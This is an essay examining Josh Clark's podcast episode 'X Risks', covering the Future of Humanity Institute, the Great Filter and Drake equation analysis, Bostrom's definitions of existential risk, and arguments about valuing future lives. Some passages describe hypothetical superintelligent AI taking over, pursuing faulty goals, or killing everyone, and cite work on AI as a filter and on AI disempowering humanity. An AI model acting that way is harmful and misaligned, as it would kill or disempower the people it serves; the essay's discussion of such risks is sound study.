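# Josh Clark on existential risk: the "X Risks" episode and its debt to Nick Bostrom

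## The episode, the researchers in it, and the Great Filter

"X Risks" is the third episode of *The End of the World with Josh Clark*, a ten-part podcast series about how humanity could come to a permanent end. The 39-minute episode came out on 7 November 2018. It is about existential risk, which covers both the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth and any lasting, drastic loss of what that life could have become. That definition and most of the ideas Clark presents come from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The episode links the previous two, in which Clark asks why the universe looks empty, to later ones about particular dangers, including artificial intelligence, experiments with viruses, and particle colliders.

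Clark came to existential risk as a broadcaster. He co-hosts *Stuff You Should Know*, a general-knowledge podcast that had recently reached a billion downloads, according to StarTalk's *Friday, We Prepare for the End of the World* (2019). In an interview for TechRadar's *'AI could send us back to the stone age'*, he said he took up the subject because "the idea that humans could accidentally wipe ourselves out is just fascinating". In Brooklyn Paper's *Doomsday talk*, a preview of his live show, he said the ideas had attracted him intellectually until he began speaking to the philosophers who work on them and realised that they meant it, which he called "a very jarring conclusion". He was despondent for a while, then wanted to inform people and get them to act, or as he put it, "to raise the alarm without being alarmist". In the series, he argues for a concern he acquired largely from his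 interviewees.

Five people besides Clark speak in "X Risks". The episode takes the concept of existential risk from Bostrom. Its framing idea, the Great Filter, comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, who also named it. Toby Ord and Sebastian Farquhar, both Oxford philosophers at the time, had taken up Bostrom's questions in their own research. David Pearce co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998; transhumanists want to use technology to improve human biology and lengthen life. The five belong to a small circle, and none of them is known for doubting that existential risk matters.

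In the eighth episode, *Embracing Catastrophe* (2018), Clark turns to the Oxford researchers for history and argument. Ord says that Bertrand Russell wrote about extinction by nuclear weapons, that Jonathan Schell, Carl Sagan and Derek Parfit recognized its wider significance in the 1980s, and that Bostrom later widened the topic from extinction to any permanent loss of humanity's potential. Farquhar argues that if physicists had had only tiny nuclear explosives but suspected they could scale them up, it would have been irresponsible not to think about what came next. He sees superintelligent AI the same way. Anders Sandberg, another of Bostrom's colleagues, speaks in this episode and the epilogue but not in "X Risks". He says that replying that an existential catastrophe has never happened before is a really bad argument, but a common one because it suits people's cognitive biases.

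### The Future of Humanity Institute

Clark presents the institute as the home of thinking about existential risk. He credits Bostrom as its founder and introduces Sandberg and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler as members. Tom Ough gives its history in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). The IT entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of the money paid for a few people to think about humanity's future for three years. Bostrom looked for people who could work across disciplines in areas with no settled method. He didn't require them to teach, and he put less and less pressure on them to publish in the usual academic ways. Their early work was largely about the ethics of human enhancement, and catastrophic risk and AI became the main subjects later.

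Clark made his series when the institute was near its height, but the trouble that led to its closure had already begun. Several of its staff told Ough that relations with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which the institute belonged, worsened in 2018. The university froze the institute's hiring in late 2020. In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him, investigated, and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024. In its final statement, the institute referred to "administrative headwinds". Bostrom says the university said it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part.

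Even people who know the work well disagree about its quality. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, told Ough that a good part of the research was of low quality, while Seth Baum, who works on catastrophic risk at another think tank, credited Bostrom for backing up his public prominence with significant research. Bostrom has since left academia and says he has had enough of it. Sandberg has joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, an independent institute in Stockholm. As of 2025, Ord was at Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford that has no tie to the university and studies the transition to superintelligent AI.

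### From a silent sky to a filter

The Great Filter argument starts from the fact that astronomers have found no signals from other civilisations and no trace of settlement, even though the galaxy holds well over a hundred billion stars and could be settled quickly by astronomical standards. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, put most published estimates of the time needed at around ten million years. The puzzle is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was.

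Hanson's answer, from 1998, is to consider every step from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across a galaxy. A planet has to be suitable, chemistry has to start copying itself, cells have to become complex, animals have to become clever, and the clever animals have to leave their planet and keep spreading. If every step were reasonably likely, some civilisation would have completed them all by now, and we would see the results. So some step or set of steps, the Great Filter, must be extremely unlikely. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) quotes the question this raises, which Hanson called ominous: "how far along this filter are we?"

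If the unlikely step was the origin of life, for example, then humanity is already past it and the silence doesn't imply a threat ahead. If all the steps up to the present are easy, then many species have reached roughly the human stage and something has stopped every one of them afterwards. Earth's history can't show which is true, because anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where the earlier steps succeeded, however rare such planets may be.

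Evidence from beyond Earth could help locate the Great Filter, and Bostrom argued in 2008 that finding life there would be bad news. Suppose a probe found life on Mars that had arisen independently of life on Earth. Two origins in one solar system would mean that life starts easily. That would rule out the origin of life as the filter and make the remaining steps, including those still ahead of us, more likely candidates. More advanced life would be worse news, because a fossil animal would rule out more past steps than a microbe would. By this reasoning a sterile Mars is good news, but only modestly so. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* points out that there may be several improbable steps, so a hard one behind us does not exclude another ahead.

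Clark then adds a claim of his own, telling his listeners that "we are now entering" the filter and that it consists of existential risks. If something ahead stops nearly every technological species, it is reasonable to look for it in the arrival of technologies powerful enough to ruin a whole planet. The problem is the assumption that the filter lies ahead.

### Does the silence tell us anything about our future?

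The Great Filter would have to stop nearly every civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues observe that if only 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves, this would do little to explain the silence. If a hundred thousand had arisen in our galaxy, a thousand would be left, any of which could have settled it. A one-in-five chance of ruin would be dreadful for humanity, but it couldn't be the filter, because four species in five would survive. The risks Clark describes could therefore be as serious as he thinks without explaining the empty sky. They could be the filter only if nearly every species, whatever its biology or politics, failed at the same stage of its history.

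The paper's main argument, which the three finished at Bostrom's own institute five months before "X Risks" came out, is that the silence needs no special explanation to begin with. Its target is the Drake equation, the standard way of estimating how many detectable civilisations the galaxy contains:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

Here R is the rate at which stars form, fp the fraction with planets, ne the number of habitable planets in each such system, fl the fraction of those on which life begins, fi the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence, fc the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, and L the number of years for which they stay detectable. People usually use a single best guess for each factor, and Sandberg and colleagues use a toy case to show why that misleads. It has nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The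 best guess for each is 0.1, which makes the chance of a civilisation at any given star one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold about a hundred civilisations, and the probability of its holding none is about 4 in 10^44. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, and this is repeated many times, the galaxy comes out empty 21 per cent of the time. This is because a few low draws can make the whole product very small, a possibility that the calculation from best guesses leaves out.

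By far the greatest uncertainty in the real equation is how readily life begins. Nobody knows how much suitable chemistry a young planet offers, or how often that chemistry produces something that can evolve, so the paper models the rate with a distribution whose standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude. The average value of N is then 27 million, but the median is 0.32. Before considering the silence, the paper gives a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and about a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Taking the silence into account raises the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 per cent and the second to between 39 and 85 per cent, depending on which observations one counts.

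The silence mainly changes the estimates for the factors with wide uncertainty, and this is the result that matters most for Clark. The median for fl falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while the median for L falls by a factor of about 2 at most. The paper therefore concludes that the improbable step probably lies in the past, and that pessimism about human survival based on the Fermi paradox is "unfounded".

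That conclusion depends heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Sandberg and colleagues give the origin of life some 200 orders of magnitude of uncertainty and give fc only two, from 0.01 to 1. The observation that changes their estimates most is the absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy. Their formula for it uses N divided by L, the rate at which new civilisations appear, so longevity cancels out. A species that wrecks itself after inventing radio but before reaching other stars would therefore have to be counted in fc, which the model allows to vary very little. They acknowledge that their conclusion could change if fc turned out to be radically uncertain, or if the uncertainty about the past steps shrank below seven orders of magnitude. Someone on Clark's side could fairly say that fc ought to be very uncertain, because nobody has watched a civilisation go through this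 period. The best answer is probably the argument about reliability, that it is much easier to believe chemistry fails to produce life on nearly every planet than to believe every kind of mind makes the same fatal mistake.

The second of those conditions also shows why Bostrom's worry about Mars still holds. Finding independent life there would remove a great deal of the uncertainty about fl, and the paper's argument depends mostly on that uncertainty. Later transitions, such as the one to complex cells, might still be hard enough to keep the filter behind us, but there would be less reason to assume so. Bostrom's view that such a discovery would be bad news is therefore compatible with his colleagues' view that the silence alone is not.

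The hard-steps model holds that human-like intelligence depended on several evolutionary transitions, each unlikely to happen in the time a planet stays habitable. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) sets out arguments against this model and treats them as arguments against the Great Filter too, on the grounds that the filter depends on the model. These arguments offer limited reassurance, because if intelligence evolves fairly easily once life exists, fewer past steps could be the filter, and anyone still puzzled by the silence has to look for an explanation in the origin of life or in the future.

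Some researchers do place the filter in the future. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) reports the astronomer Michael Garrett's proposal that advanced AI could be a filter that cuts short the lives of technological civilisations. This is close to what Clark says, but it singles out one danger from his list. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) also puts a possible filter ahead of us, at the point where a planet-bound industrial civilisation would begin to expand through space using AI-run industry. But a species that never made this transition could survive on its home planet for a very long time. The same paper recalls Geoffrey Landis's suggestion that settlement might spread patchily and leave whole regions of the galaxy untouched, and a proposal by Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum that the civilisations which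 last are the ones that expand slowly or not at all. Any of these last three possibilities could explain why we see no sign of other civilisations, without requiring mass extinction.

Clark gives a better reason for alarm in *Embracing Catastrophe*. He says the chance that any one laboratory lets an altered pathogen escape is remote, but the combined risk grows as more laboratories run more risky experiments. This argument would hold even if the galaxy had many other civilisations.

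## What counts as an existential risk

In "X Risks", Clark defines an existential risk as one that would end humankind. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), the paper that introduced the concept, defines it more broadly, as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Clark leaves out the second outcome. If billions of people lived on under a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, Bostrom would call it an existential catastrophe, but it wouldn't fit Clark's definition because humankind would still exist.

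The third episode leaves out catastrophes that humanity survives but never recovers from, though Clark covers them elsewhere. They come up five episodes later, in Ord's short history of the subject in *Embracing Catastrophe*. In the TechRadar interview, Clark himself says that "even if we continue on as a species", we could never get back to where we had been. He contrasts this with climate change, which he thinks could send us back to the Stone Age without being an existential risk, since the survivors could rebuild.

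Many people who work on the subject use the narrower definition. The technology-ethics think tank IEET's essay *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* cites the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which described an existential risk as a threat to the existence of our entire species. Bostrom came close to this in 2002 when he wrote of humankind as a whole being in peril. The narrower definition has the advantage that anyone can check objectively whether a species has died out, whereas deciding whether it has lost its potential requires a view about what would have been worth having.

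In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom changed "annihilate" to "premature extinction" and "potential" to "potential for desirable future development" in the definition. He included "premature" because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, at the latest when the universe runs out of usable energy. If humanity has achieved a reasonably large part of what it could by then, Bostrom calls the outcome an existential success. The word "desirable" adds a value judgment to the definition, and most of the later argument is about that judgment.

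"Risk" here also means risk as far as anyone can tell at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it couldn't have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first existential risk that people created. He later compared this to entering an empty cave, which is unsafe if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives there. For the same reason, he includes disasters at particle colliders, even though the best current physics seems to rule them out.

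### Scope and severity

Bostrom picks out existential risks by their place in a grid. The 2002 version has six cells. A bad event can affect one person, a local group or all of humankind, and those affected can either endure it or not. By 2013 Bostrom had added a column for harms that people barely notice and two rows for harms that reach into the future. His own examples fill the cells:

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
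|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Trans-generational | Loss of one species of beetle | Dark age | Ageing |
| Pan-generational | Loss of one original Picasso | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risk |

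An endurable event does significant harm without completely ruining people's quality of life. A crushing event kills people or leaves them permanently and drastically worse off. Trans-generational events affect humanity for many generations, and pan-generational events affect all or almost all future generations. Ageing is presumably in the trans-generational row because it kills people in one generation after another, but medicine might someday stop it. The grid leaves out a third variable, probability.

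Clark applies the scheme to two cases. In one, the mascot of the Richmond Flying Squirrels, a minor-league baseball team in Virginia, falls, and Clark rates this "local, endurable". Under Bostrom's scheme, harm to one person is personal, so the accident would belong with the stolen car if the performer recovered and with the fatal crash if the performer died. "Local" makes sense only if the affected group is the team and its followers, who would recover even if the performer died.

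Clark also judges global nuclear war by how the group fares as a whole. He calls it "transgenerational endurable", the same rating he gives the dark age. But Bostrom's "crushing" includes death, so a war that killed most people alive would be crushing for them, and for the survivors too if their quality of life never recovered. That rating would put the war in the same cell as ageing, next to existential risk. Only scope would then separate it from an existential risk, and it would count as one if the damage reached nearly all future generations rather than many. Clark's rating makes the war fall short in severity as well, so it seems further from an existential catastrophe than it is.

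The earlier paper partly supports Clark's reading. In it, Bostrom called a global disaster endurable if humanity could eventually recover, and his examples included a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade. By 2013 he had classed a short-lived global tyranny as "crushing". Neither version has a rule for a population in which some people die and the rest recover, so the rating depends on who is counted as affected.

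Bostrom, however, did not assume that humanity would survive an all-out nuclear war. In 2002 he ranked it second in a list of possible sudden extinctions, ordered roughly by probability. He reasoned that nobody understood the climatic effects well, that future arms races might produce larger arsenals than the Cold War had, and that civilisation might collapse even if some people survived. Uncertainty about humanity's survival was enough to make the risk existential. He did not include smaller exchanges, such as one between India and Pakistan. Clark is rating a war that humanity is assumed to survive, so his label and Bostrom's list can both be right.

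### The four classes

The grid separates existential risks from all others. Bostrom then divides existential risks into four classes, all based on technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has close to the greatest feasible productive power and control over nature. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build artificial minds. It counts as mature even if it has done none of these things, as long as it could do them quickly and easily.

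*Human extinction* means that humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.

*Permanent stagnation* means that humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Civilisation might collapse for good, level off, or keep collapsing and recovering. Bostrom doubts that repeated collapse could go on indefinitely, because each cycle brings another chance of either reaching maturity or collapsing without recovery.

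*Flawed realisation* means that humanity reaches technological maturity but permanently achieves only a small part of the value it could have had. Bostrom calls this unconsummated realisation if the technology never serves a good purpose, and ephemeral realisation if things go well at first but are bound to degenerate.

*Subsequent ruination* means that humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them permanently. Bostrom thinks this is fairly unlikely, because a civilisation spread over many worlds could survive the loss of one, would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and would be better at foreseeing trouble. He thinks the main danger would be hostile intelligence from outside, such as aliens.

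These classes replaced the bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers of 2002. A bang was a relatively sudden extinction, and a crunch left people alive but permanently blocked their development into posthumanity. In a shriek, posthumanity arrived but in a very narrow form, and in a whimper it slowly lost what makes life valuable. The old and new lists don't match exactly. Slow conquest by aliens was a whimper in 2002 but would now be subsequent ruination. A slow loss of values through competition was also a whimper, but would now be an ephemeral realisation if it followed a good start.

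In Bostrom's scheme, permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe even if every generation was content. For example, people might live comfortably on Earth, with roughly today's technology, until the Sun made the planet uninhabitable about a billion years from now. Bostrom compares what happens with what could have happened, and the loss looks enormous only if the lives that were never lived count for a great deal.

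### Where Clark's examples belong

A genetic bottleneck is a fall in population so severe that the survivors carry only a small part of the species' former genetic variety. It isn't an existential catastrophe in itself, since a population can recover from one. It would lead to human extinction if the survivors died out, or to permanent stagnation if they lived on but could never rebuild. Bostrom mentions the irreversible degeneration of the human gene pool as one way a collapse could become permanent.

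Grey goo is a mass of microscopic machines that copy themselves out of whatever they can consume until the biosphere is gone. Bostrom classed it as a bang. He ranked an accidental release well below a deliberate one, because careful engineers could make the machines depend on a rare chemical or keep them in sealed containers. In the later scheme, goo that escaped from an early nanotechnology laboratory and killed everyone would count as human extinction. It would count as subsequent ruination only if humanity had already reached technological maturity, which requires far more than the ability to build such machines. A mature civilisation would also probably have defences against them, and perhaps people living on other planets.

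Runaway superintelligence is harder to classify, and Bostrom listed it under both bangs and shrieks. In his example of a bang, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. In a shriek, the machine takes over and carries out faulty goals in a posthuman world.

The 2013 classes make this harder still, because Bostrom's "humanity" is broader than the biological species, *Homo sapiens*, with which Clark opens his episode. Bostrom means all intelligent life that originates on Earth, where "intelligent" means able to develop language, science, technology and a culture that accumulates. A superintelligent machine built on Earth would qualify, so "humanity" would survive if the machine killed every human being and carried on. Whether that was an existential catastrophe would depend on what the machine did next.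 Bostrom imagines unconscious machines replacing us and creating a very wealthy future with arguably nobody in it who matters morally. That would be a flawed realisation. If the machines were conscious and flourishing, his definition might not count the outcome as an existential catastrophe, however terrible the killing had been.

Bostrom chose the broad meaning of "humanity" because he sees no reason to think that species boundaries mark what we have reason to value. Our descendants might change themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, and this need not be a loss. He suggests that permanently ruling out any such change might be an existential catastrophe, a view that fits his transhumanism. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds no clear agreement on what people mean by the word when they discuss humanity's extinction, and argues that whether and how we ought to prevent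 extinction often depends on which meaning is used. Clark's opening is closer than Bostrom's definition to the concerns of someone who cares about the human species in particular.

A world government that hardens into a permanent dictatorship is the clearest case for including the second half of the definition. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world with only one independent agent at its highest level of organisation. He says a singleton could be a democratic world government with many different groups inside it, but the danger is a bad one that nobody can remove. He imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement coming to dominate the world and using advanced surveillance or mind control to stay in power. If such a regime stopped technological progress, the result would be permanent stagnation. If it reached technological maturity but then used its powers for very little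 of value, the result would be a flawed realisation.

Bostrom also sees a singleton as a possible safeguard, so a listener who hears only about the dictatorship would miss part of his view. Without a singleton, rival powers might fight, or race to settle space and use up its resources merely to stay ahead of each other. He concedes that any authority strong enough to monitor the whole world population would, without adequate safeguards, create serious existential risks of its own.

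### Who decides what is a loss?

Bostrom acknowledges that human extinction and permanent stagnation are matters of fact, at least in principle, but that identifying a flawed realisation or a subsequent ruination requires deciding what a good future would contain. He thinks some cases are easy. Almost everyone would agree that something had gone badly wrong if a few people scraped a miserable living in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology lay unused. Other cases are harder, and Bostrom counts the chance of misjudging them as an existential risk. Even if a perfectly reliable genie offered humanity any future it wanted, and everyone agreed on one, they might choose a future that only looked good.

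In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers definitions that might avoid the problem. She begins with extinction and refines it to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. She adds "sentient" because she thinks the capacity for well-being is part of what makes humans matter. This definition is purely descriptive, but she rejects it as too narrow because it leaves out permanent tyranny and a collapse without recovery.

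Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe by a loss of "potential", but it isn't clear what potential is. It might be the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves tests this reading with a global dictatorship that has about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown and will otherwise last until humanity dies out. The best future is still possible, so hardly any potential has been lost, yet the takeover is surely the kind of event the concept is meant to cover. Potential might instead be what we could expect if humanity acted as well as it possibly could. But this reading leaves out the cases that matter, because people worry about many of these scenarios precisely because they don't expect humanity to act well.

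Greaves concludes that potential should mean expected value, the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability and added up. On the version she leans towards, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

V is the value of the future and p is the set of probabilities that the available evidence supports. p_C and p_X are those probabilities adjusted on the supposition that C happens, or that humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct. The left side is the expected value lost if C happens, and the bracket on the right is the expected value lost through extinction. The fraction α is the share of the extinction loss that C must reach to qualify, and Greaves thinks either 90 or 50 per cent would be reasonable. Suppose that extinction would lower expected value by 100 units, and that life under the dictatorship is worth nothing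 beyond the 1 per cent chance of escape. The takeover would then lower it by about 99 units, which qualifies under either threshold.

The adjustment has to reflect what C would cause, not merely what it would reveal. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent, while its subjects still reasonably hope to overthrow it. When they learn the truth, they expect a far worse future, but the discovery hasn't made the future any worse, since the catastrophe was the takeover.

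Greaves's definition openly depends on values and measures other catastrophes against extinction. She notes that this works only if extinction would be enormously bad, which some moral views deny. Unlike Bostrom's definition, hers doesn't require permanence. If a sadist this century created and tortured a vast number of people, and life returned to normal after 2200, the loss in expected value could be as great as from extinction. Greaves calls this case unrealistic and says one might restore the permanence requirement to exclude it. Such additions narrow the concept but make it easier to apply to the cases people worry about.

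*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses more descriptive categories: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence and any means of regaining it. It separates them partly to avoid confusing the plausible claim that AI could do serious harm with the much stronger claim that it could eliminate humanity. But these categories are a less reliable guide to how good or bad an outcome would be. If machines made every decision for ever, and made them well, people would still be disempowered, but the future might be a good one by Bostrom's standard.

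Bostrom's word "drastic" causes a separate difficulty, and *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, illustrates it with another world government. Terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and the chance of extinction this century is 1 per cent. A strong world government would reduce that to zero, but it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. A loss of 5 per cent isn't drastic, so it isn't an existential catastrophe, and anyone who cares only about preventing existential catastrophes has to choose the government. The paper splits the effect of an action into two parts:

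change in expected value = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if catastrophe is avoided. The letter x stands for the action and b for doing nothing. If a future without the government is worth 100, the added safety is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the permanent loss of quality is worth 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, so the government leaves the world 4 units worse off.

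Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He has also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would come close to the best possible course over time, in which case a loss of 5 per cent would seldom last. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a permanent dictator could steer society towards almost anything, good or bad, and might learn what was right and not care. That seems correct, so Clark's permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe only if it also wasted most of what the future could have been worth, which depends largely on what the dictator wants.

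## How much the lives of future people count

Clark's case for worrying about extinction rests mostly on people who haven't been born. In "X Risks" the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Vastly more people could live in the future than have lived so far.
2. Their lives could be good.
3. Their lives count.
4. So protecting their chance to exist matters enormously.

The numbers behind the opening premise come from Bostrom. Philosophers' objections are mostly to the premise that these lives count, which includes claims Clark doesn't spell out.

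### How many people there could be

Bostrom's smaller estimate assumes that humanity stays on Earth, and that the planet remains habitable for another billion years and can sustain at least a billion people at a time. That gives 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about 100 years each. Roughly a hundred billion people have lived so far, so there could be a hundred thousand future people for each of them. The assumed population is conservative, at only about an eighth of today's, but the assumed time span is much less so.

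The larger estimate is for minds that run on computers. Bostrom assumes that a star can power 10^42 operations per second and that a human brain performs 10^17, so one star could run 10^25 brains at once. Stars last 5 billion years on average, and some 10^19 of them are within reach:

(10^42 ÷ 10^17) × (5 × 10^9 years) × 10^19 ≈ 10^54 years of life

That is 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Clark credits the figure for a star's computing power to the novelist Ray Bradbury. In a note, Bostrom credits it to Robert Bradbury, a futurist who was assuming efficient computers built with advanced nanotechnology. Clark's error makes an engineering estimate sound like fiction, but it doesn't change the total.

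Only the larger figure depends on machines being conscious. Clark defends that possibility with the "hard problem" of consciousness, the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the question of why physical processes in a brain come with any experience at all. Until someone answers that question, nobody can rule out or prove that the same processes in a computer would come with experience too. Even if computers can't be conscious, Bostrom's estimate for biological people in space is 10^32 lives, or 10^34 years of life, assuming one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years.

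### From a number to a priority

Bostrom then multiplies. A millionth of a percentage point is 10^-8, or one chance in a hundred million. If extinction would cost at least 10^16 lives, lowering its probability by that much is worth

10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8 lives

which is a hundred million. For the larger figure he allows only a 1 per cent chance that it is right, which leaves 10^50 lives, and he considers cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10^-20. Those inputs give 10^30 lives. Bostrom's own wording, a hundred billion times a billion lives, comes to only 10^20, so he undersold his result by a factor of ten billion.

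Bostrom writes that one might conclude that the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than any ordinary good, even the certain saving of a billion lives. He proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In a note he concedes that this kind of reasoning has unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances. The concession is serious because the calculation using 10^-20 depends entirely on an extremely small chance.

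### What the sum takes for granted

Before doing any arithmetic, Bostrom explicitly assumes that lives usually have significant positive value and that this value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that a life of a given length and quality is worth the same whenever it takes place, whether or not the person already exists. He calls these assumptions a simplified version of one class of moral theories and doesn't try to settle whether they are correct.

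Clark tells his listeners that future lives count. Nearly everyone agrees in one sense, since it would be wrong to bury poison where it will hurt people born in 300 years. Adding up the lives of everyone who could be born depends on the stronger claim that it is bad if some of those people never are. Clark does not say that lives should be added up this way, or that a life counts the same whether or not the person will exist anyway.

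To separate the two claims, suppose that everyone now alive freely decides to have no children. Nobody regrets it, machines look after the last old people, and in about a century the last person dies peacefully. On Bostrom's assumptions, this outcome is almost as bad as the murder of everyone tomorrow. Both outcomes lose the same 10^16 future lives, and eight billion murders add less than a millionth to the loss. Someone who accepts this arithmetic can still say that murder is wrong for reasons beyond its results, but few people would consider the two outcomes almost equally bad.

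Bostrom doesn't insist that every such ending would be a mistake. The childless world would meet his definition of an existential catastrophe, because humanity would die out before reaching technological maturity, but the definition doesn't require the outcome to be bad. He even thinks humanity should ideally acquire the means to end itself in case long and careful deliberation favours a quick end, though he thinks that fairly unlikely.

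On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Nobody in the childless world is worse off, and never being born deprives no one. Raising the number of missing lives from 10^16 to 10^52 doesn't make that world worse, because each of those lives counts for nothing. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, mostly argues on other grounds, but he says that neutrality about creating happy people may outweigh even astronomical numbers.

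The person-affecting view faces two problems. Suppose a government can either conserve a resource or use it up. The choice will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a couple of centuries entirely different people will be alive. If the government uses the resource up, those people will have poorer lives than others would have had in their place, but they would otherwise never have existed. The policy is therefore worse for nobody, so on a strict person-affecting view, there is nothing wrong with it. Derek Parfit made this problem famous in 1984. It is also hard to explain why it would be wrong to create a person whose whole life would be agony if the interests of people who don't exist yet can't count against an outcome.

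These are good reasons to doubt the strict version. They don't show that a missing happy life matters as much as a death, but Bostrom's argument hardly depends on that. Even if a missing life mattered only a thousandth as much, 10^16 missing lives would be as bad as ten trillion deaths.

A critic can also reject adding up the value of lives. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) observes that recent arguments for giving the far future priority all appeal in some way to its astronomical scale. Scale matters much less if we judge a population by its average well-being. Suppose that lives up to now have been worth 50 on average and that all future lives would be worth 80. Then 10^16 future lives would bring the average almost to 80, and 10^52 would raise it almost no further. Averaging has odd results too, since adding a good life makes a population worse whenever that life is below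 the average. Its results are also closer to those of adding if the count includes a population much larger than any we can affect, such as all the animals that have ever lived, because doubling the number of extra lives then nearly doubles their small effect on the average.

### Bostrom without the unborn

In recent work Bostrom has reasoned from the other side. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to build AI far more capable than people if only the interests of those now alive matter. In his simplest model they have 40 years left on average without it. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching the AI kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

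(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and this is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. When he lets safety improve with time, the model often recommends waiting, though seldom for more than a few years unless the danger starts very high and falls slowly.

Counting future people can make a delay worthwhile despite the deaths that occur during it. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If 10^16 future lives are at stake, a year's delay that lowered the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save more lives than that in expectation. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best from an impersonal standpoint if they made extinction less likely.

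Bostrom hasn't disowned that argument. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a note that he had also planned an impersonal analysis but set it aside because of length. A comment in the discussion of the paper suggests that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible complex view, or one caucus in a "moral parliament" of competing theories. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he is 65, so one can share his alarm without giving weight to the lives of future people.

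### Would humanity last that long?

Thorstad accepts Bostrom's ethics for the sake of argument but disputes his numbers. Bostrom's 10^-8 is a cut in the probability of extinction at any time in the next billion years, and humanity would face a risk of extinction in each of those ten million centuries. If the risk per century is r, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that chance to be at least 10^-8, r has to be below about two in a million. People who study existential risk have often put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent. Bostrom's seemingly tiny cut therefore requires a risk about a hundred thousand times lower than that, maintained through centuries that nobody now alive can control.

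Suppose instead that we can affect only our own century and that the risk afterwards stays at 20 per cent. With a billion lives per century, the expected number of future lives falls from 10^16 to 4 billion. At 1 per cent it is about a hundred billion. On Thorstad's model, lowering this century's risk by an amount f is worth

(lives per century) × f ÷ r

so Bostrom's 10^-8 would save 50 lives instead of a hundred million. The more dangerous the world is, the less it helps to make one century safer, because a later catastrophe will probably kill the people whom the effort was meant to protect.

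This can change a practical decision. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. Under the most favourable of their three models, each year of life saved would cost between 12.5 cents and $5. Thorstad assumes a 20 per cent total risk and a benefit confined to this century, and gets a cost of $250 to $1,000. He estimates that the best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100.

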